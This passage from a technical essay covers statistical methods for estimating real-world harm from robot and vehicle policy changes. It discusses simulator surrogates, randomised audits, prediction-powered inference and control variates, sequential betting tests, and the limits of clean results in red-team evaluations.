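These predictions all assume that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper, and it can fail even after excellent results. In advanced colorectal cancer, an analysis of ten trials found a trial-level R² of 0.98 between progression-free and overall survival. A more recent analysis of 22 trials found 0.46. The correlation fell from 0.99, which is clearly valid by IQWiG's cut-offs, to 0.68, which is just low enough to be invalid. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments after progression may weaken the link, because survival then depends more on what happens after the first drug stops working.

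The same could happen to a robot company that starts using remote operators to take over after a near miss. Near misses would then lead to injuries less often, so the company's older records would overstate how many injuries a policy prevents by avoiding near misses.

Combining different kinds of change can also create a relationship that is useless for the decision at hand. Suppose a company's records contain equal numbers of software patches and sensor upgrades. The average patch makes simulated cost and real harm worse by 3 units each, and the average upgrade improves both by 3. Within each kind, the two effects have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. Across all the records, each effect has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 and their covariance is 9, so

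$$R^2=\frac{9^2}{10\times10}=0.81.$$

The 0.81 reflects only the fact that upgrades do better than patches. It does not help an engineer decide which patch to release.

Schultzberg also simulated two classes of changes with R² values of 0.72 and 0.02, and the combined data had an R² of 0.27. A threshold based on the combined data was set for a target risk of 5%, but 10.6% of the changes released from the weaker class had no benefit or did harm. A threshold based on the weaker class alone would have sent all of that class's changes for testing.

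Companies should therefore define classes before looking at the results and estimate the relationship separately in each class. Each class may then contain very little data. The Upworthy changes fell into ten classes of 9 to 27 changes each, too few to establish a relationship in any of them. Bujkiewicz and colleagues describe models that share information between classes without assuming that they all have the same relationship. These models need at least three classes and a fairly large number of trials.

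Engineers may also not know which classes exist. In another of Schultzberg's simulations, a fifth of the changes belonged to a hidden class with a weaker link between test score and outcome. The estimated R² was 0.34, close to the true 0.33, but 26% of the released changes had no benefit or did harm, compared with a target of 10%.

Robot companies rarely deploy a policy that looks worse in simulation, so their records mostly contain changes that passed an earlier check. This narrows the range of simulated effects, which can make the noise correction very inaccurate. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the true R² is 0.6, the true variances are 1 and the noise variances are 0.5. If the records include only changes with above-average test scores, the observed variance of those scores falls from 1.5 to about 0.55. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.5 leaves 0.05, and the formula gives an impossible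 R² of about 2.4. The standard fix for impossible values changes this to 1, so a moderately good surrogate looks perfect. A company can correct for the selection, but only if it knows what the earlier check was.

### Drift and randomised audits

Once a company releases changes based on simulated results alone, it stops learning whether those releases help. It still gets real results from the changes it sends for testing, but those changes had worse simulated scores. Schultzberg proves that the data from the tested changes are compatible with any failure rate among the released ones, from 0% to 100%.

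The remedy is a randomised audit, in which the company runs full experiments on a random selection of the changes it would have released anyway. The audited changes are then a fair sample of its releases.

Schultzberg simulated a company whose test stops working for the largest improvements. Beyond a true gain of 2 points, further gains in the test score made the outcome worse, as might happen if developers learned to exploit the test. Without audits, 31% of released changes had no benefit or did harm, three times the promised 10%. Monitoring the changes that still went through A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. Auditing 40% of releases detected the problem in 96%, typically three or four rounds of releases after it began.

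For a delivery fleet, an audit would mean installing the new policy on a random half of the robots and leaving the old policy on the rest. This exposes the public to no more of the new policy than a full release would. Auditing changes that the simulator rejected is harder to justify, because it would put apparently dangerous policies on the street.

Audits detect a problem only as fast as real outcomes accumulate. A software company may see thousands of customer-support conversations in a day, but the operator of a sidewalk fleet might wait months for a single injury. In the meantime, the operator could audit real violations.

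### Who has enough data on harm

Schultzberg's main example assumes 200 past changes with measured outcomes. With 100 changes, the estimated threshold was too lax in 20% of simulations, even though all the model's assumptions were true. Medical researchers have managed with 8 to 25 trials, but those trials often had thousands of patients and many deaths or relapses.

Robot companies have a much harder time because injuries are rare. Suppose policy changes typically alter the injury rate by about 20% (a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale). If a trial splits the fleet evenly and records $D$ injuries in total, the noise variance of the estimated effect is about $4/D$. A reliability of just 0.5 requires a noise variance of 0.04, and therefore 100 injuries per change. The hypothetical sidewalk fleet, at one injury per ten million crossings, would need 27 years to test one change.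 Waymo's entire record of about 183 injury crashes would be enough to test fewer than two changes.

Large carmakers that send driver-assistance updates to cars already on the road are better placed to run such trials. A million cars each driven 10,000 miles a year would have about 100 injury crashes a day at the human crash rate Waymo uses for comparison. A carmaker would have to assign updates at random, record which crashes happened with the software in control, and keep the simulated scores for each version. Even then, the results might not apply to driverless cars or sidewalk robots, because a human driver who can take over prevents some of the harm. Insurers have plenty of injury claims but would need the carmaker's simulated scores to pair with them.

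Pairs of simulated and real violations are much easier to collect. Suppose a robot arm breaks a rule in about 30% of runs, and policy changes typically alter that rate by 10 percentage points. Measuring each real effect with a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 real runs per policy, or 6,800 runs for twenty changes with two policies tested for each. At six minutes a run, the pace of the Habitat experiments on a real robot, that is 680 hours of robot time. A laboratory could manage this, but the estimate would still be imprecise. Even if the effects were measured without noise, twenty pairs with an R² of 0.6 would give a 95% confidence interval for R² of roughly 0.25 to 0.8.

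## Estimating real harm from many simulated runs and few real ones

A company with no such record of past changes can still test the policy it wants to release next by running it a limited number of times on the street and as often as it likes in the simulator, then combining the results. The real runs correct the simulator's errors, and the simulated runs reduce the random error that comes from having few real runs.

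### What a clean set of real runs shows

If a policy breaks a safety rule in a fraction $p$ of runs, independently from one run to the next, the chance that $n$ runs pass without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper 95% confidence limit after $n$ clean runs:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, a policy with no violations in n runs has a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on its violation rate. After 30 clean runs the limit is about 10%, so the policy could still break a rule in one run out of ten. After 3,000 clean runs it is about 0.1%.

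Showing that injuries are rare takes far more real crossings. A fleet would need 30 million crossings without an injury to show that its robots hurt someone in fewer than one crossing in ten million. At 100,000 crossings a day, that takes 300 days. A policy with an injury rate of one in twenty million would have only a 22% chance of completing all 30 million crossings without an injury.

In *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that they do no worse, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles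 come close to the smaller figure, but that figure applies to miles driven without a death, with unchanged software, on the national mix of roads. Waymo has updated its software and counts only miles in five metropolitan areas.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. (In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful behaviour.) Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is $p$ or that it is half of $p$. A clean result multiplies the odds on the worse hypothesis by

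$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

With 520 trials, the size of one widely used set of harmful prompts, and even odds to begin with, the results are:

| Harm rate $p$ | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Probability of the worse hypothesis after a clean result | Clean trials needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 49% | 46,049 |

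Seeing no failures is strong evidence for the safer hypothesis at 1%, but almost none at 0.01%. At 1%, even a single failure would favour the safer hypothesis, because the worse one predicts about five failures.

The trials also have to be independent, which repeated runs on one route are not. To correct for this, Kaur suggests dividing the number of trials by $1+(m-1)c$, where $m$ is the number of trials in each group and $c$ is the correlation within a group, though this is only an approximation. If a company's 3,000 clean runs are 30 repeats on each of 100 routes, and $c$ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 770 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%.

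### Correcting the simulator with matched pairs

A matched pair consists of a real run and a simulated run of the same policy under the same conditions. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the real run in pair $i$ has a violation and 0 otherwise, and let $X_i$ be the same for the simulated run. The company has $n$ pairs and a further $N$ simulated runs, whose average is $\bar X_N$. It estimates the real violation rate as

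$$\hat p=\bar X_N+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (Y_i-X_i).$$

On average, the first term equals the simulated rate, and the second equals the real rate minus the simulated rate. Adding them cancels the simulated rate, so the estimate is unbiased however wrong the simulator is. If the simulator never records a violation, it contributes zero to both terms, and the estimate is the average of the real runs. This approach is called prediction-powered inference.

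Suppose a company has 100 pairs of real and simulated runs, with 6 real violations and 5 simulated ones, and a further 100,000 simulated runs have a violation rate of 3%. The simulator would normally record 3 violations in 100 runs, so the 100 test conditions were probably harder than usual. The formula adjusts for this and gives an estimated real violation rate of 3% + (6% − 5%) = 4%.

A full adjustment is too much if simulated violations say little about real ones. The control variates method, an older technique for reducing noise, therefore applies a weight $w$:

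$$\hat p_w=\bar Y-w\,(\bar X_n-\bar X_N),$$

where $\bar Y$ and $\bar X_n$ are the real and simulated averages over the pairs. A weight of 0 ignores the simulator, and a weight of 1 gives the previous formula. The estimate is unbiased for any weight chosen in advance. With unlimited simulated runs, the best weight is $\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)/\operatorname{Var}(X)$, and the variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_w)=(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n},$$

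where $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated results within pairs. A poor simulator lowers $\rho$ and makes the estimate less precise, but does not bias it.

Take 100 pairs, a real rate of 5% and a simulated rate of 3%. If both runs have a violation in 2% of pairs, the covariance is 0.02 − 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0185. Dividing by the two standard deviations, $\sqrt{0.0475\times0.0291}=0.0372$, gives a correlation of about 0.5. More overlap helps considerably:

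| Pairs in which both runs have a violation | Correlation | Best weight | Variance removed | Standard error | Real runs that would be as precise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator not used | | 0 | 0% | 2.2 points | 100 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 25% | 1.9 points | 133 |
| 2.8% | 0.71 | 0.91 | 51% | 1.5 points | 203 |

If fewer than about 1.6% of pairs have a violation in both runs, a weight of 1 makes the estimate less precise than one based on the real runs alone.

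Even if every simulated violation had a real counterpart, the simulator would still miss two-fifths of the real violations, so it could remove at most 59% of the variance. In ManiGuard's robot-arm tests, where the simulator recorded far fewer violations than occurred on the real arm, the maximum would be 28%.

Even if the simulator removes 51% of the variance for both policies, distinguishing a violation rate of 5% from one of 2.5% still takes about 440 real runs per policy, compared with about 900 for a conventional test.

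Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, connect this method to the surrogates used in medical research. The simulated result does not have to meet Prentice's criteria, because the company measures the real outcome under the new policy and uses the surrogate only to make the estimate more precise. Ji and colleagues also add a step that learns from the pairs how best to convert predictions into outcomes. In large samples, their method is at least as precise as using the real data alone, even if it learns the conversion badly. For a robot, the useful prediction may be something other than a simulated violation. Even if glasses never fall over in the simulator, the simulated force on a glass could still help if it predicts which real glasses fall.

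### Measured savings

*Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) had already proposed control variates as a way to cut the number of tests a vehicle needs. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested prediction-powered inference on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used control variates for cars and a walking robot. They report these savings:

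| Test | Pairs | What the score measures | Correlation | Real runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, policy trained on one object | 60 | Partial success | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Arm, π0, four starting positions | 60 | Partial success | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Arm, π0, three easier positions | 60 | Partial success | −0.05 | None |
| Car at intersections | 138 | Closest distance to another vehicle | 0.995 | 83% |
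| Four-legged robot | 200 | Error in following a commanded speed | 0.07 | Under 1% |

The variance formula predicts a saving of about 48% in the first row. Badithela and colleagues probably save less because they give the simulator full weight and use confidence intervals that hold for any number of trials. Their arm results also show that the benefit is fragile. Dropping one difficult starting position made π0's success more consistent, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained.

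The car's correlation is probably so high because the simulator rebuilds recorded scenes and the same policy drives in both simulation and reality. With 781 extra simulated events, 138 real ones gave as precise an estimate of the average distance as 807 real ones alone. But that average was about 10 metres, and knowing it accurately is little help in estimating how often a car comes within half a metre of someone.

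For the walking robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. The correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6%, because training the network used a fifth to a quarter of the pairs.

None of these scores is a violation rate. The closest to one is from another test in *Sim2Val*, which estimates how often a car's time-to-collision drops below one second at intersections. It compares a simulator that needs little compute, in which other vehicles follow fixed paths, with one that needs more, in which they react, so both sets of runs are simulated. The correlation was 0.43. With the test's 565 pairs and 1,320 extra runs, the formula gives a variance reduction of about 13%.

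Sohail and colleagues tried to steer a rover off its track under matched simulated and real conditions. Across 120 comparisons, simulated and real violations had a correlation of 0.53, enough to reduce the variance of the real-harm estimate by about 28%. If simulated failures occurred in only 5% of conditions instead of about half, with the same error rates, the reduction would be about 4%.

### Testing a candidate on the current policy's records

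Collecting matched pairs requires running a new policy in the real world before anyone knows whether it is safe. Dejavu, a November 2026 method by Tangri and Calliess, avoids this by reweighting records from the policy already in use.

The test works like a series of bets. Engineers start with an imaginary capital of 1 and, before looking at each recorded run, bet that its reweighted cost will be below the limit. With costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a run that costs $y$ multiplies the capital by

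$$1+\lambda(\ell-y),$$

where $\ell$ is the limit and $\lambda$ is the stake. If the candidate's true average cost is at or above the limit, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 5%, engineers can check the capital after every batch of runs and release the candidate once it reaches 20. Checking often does not raise the chance of a mistake.

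A bad simulator does not weaken this guarantee, but it tends to produce candidates with less margin below the limit. These candidates either need more real data to pass or never pass.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on simulated tasks, including one in which a running robot had to stay under a speed limit. The robot's motors were 10% to 30% stronger in the simulator that stood in for the real world than in the one used for training. Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million steps of "real" data on this task, which would take about 270 hours of operation at ten decisions a second.

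The guarantee also depends on an assumption that did not fully hold. Dejavu caps the weight on any part of a run at about 2.7, which makes the estimated cost too low if the cap applies. Without capping, the average weight would be 1, but in the running task it was 0.80. If a fifth of the weight were missing at every step, the estimated cost could be too low by up to 20, when the limit is 5. The real error is probably much smaller, because the early steps of a run count most and their weights have had little time to grow. A company should still check this average before relying on the guarantee.

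### Harms too rare to appear in the real runs

If 100,000 matched crossings produce no injuries in either the real or the simulated runs, every difference is zero. The correction is therefore zero, and the combined estimate equals the simulator's own injury rate. The usual standard error of the correction is also zero, which makes the correction look certain.

The real rate could be 3 in 100,000. If real injuries were unrelated to simulated ones, that rate would not affect the simulated results and would still produce a record with no real injuries 5% of the time. More simulation therefore cannot bring the upper limit much below $3/n$ without an assumption about how real and simulated injuries are related.

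Dejavu has the same difficulty. When each trip costs 1 if somebody is hurt and 0 otherwise, its expected data requirement is at least about

$$\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)\,\rho_{\max}}{\ell-J},$$

where $\rho_{\max}$ is the cap on the weights and $J$ is the candidate's true injury rate. With a limit of one injury per ten million crossings, a candidate at half that rate, a cap of 2.7 and $\alpha$ at 5%, this comes to about 330 million crossings, or nine years for the sidewalk fleet.

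Companies can estimate violations from paired simulated and real runs, then use crash records to estimate how many violations lead to injury. Alternatively, they can use extreme value theory to extrapolate from near misses. Both options bring back assumptions that the pairs were meant to remove.

Searching for failures can provide more evidence per trial than waiting for them. Kaur gives an example in which a search succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful search cuts the odds that a system is dangerous by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 ordinary trials without harm would when the harm rate in question is 0.1%. If the search also succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, an unsuccessful one cuts the odds by only a third. Engineers have to test the search on policies they already know to be dangerous and on policies they know to be acceptable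 to find out which case applies. Kaur finds that AI laboratories almost never report these success rates.

Some harms are too serious to risk in any real trial. Nobody can ethically run a few hundred trials with real toddlers to see how often a robot knocks one over. Engineers can use a dummy, but it won't reproduce the way a toddler runs after a ball or suddenly changes direction.

### Real tests unlike deployment

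Matched pairs measure the simulator's error only in the conditions where the real runs took place. In ManiGuard's tableware task, a company that paired only runs from the original scene would have estimated a violation rate of 4%, but the real arm's rate in the altered scenes was 59%.

Kaur argues that a test that finds no harm can't set an upper limit on harm in use, because all the harm could occur in situations that testers almost never try but users meet constantly. Kaur compared two sets of red-team prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, but nobody has published a large collection of those.

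The extra simulated runs also have to match the conditions of the real ones. Badithela and colleagues drew their real objects from a set of about 120 and most of their simulated ones from a separate library of over 2,100, after removing types with no real counterpart. If the library's objects are easier to grasp, the estimated success rate will be too high, and running more simulations will not fix it.

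Reweighting can correct a known imbalance. If half of a company's pairs took place at night but only a tenth of its trips do, it can estimate the night and day rates separately and weight each by its share of trips. This does not work for conditions missing from the pairs. If the company had never tested at a junction like the one in Tallinn where the robot crossed on red, it would have no measurement of the simulator's error there to reweight.
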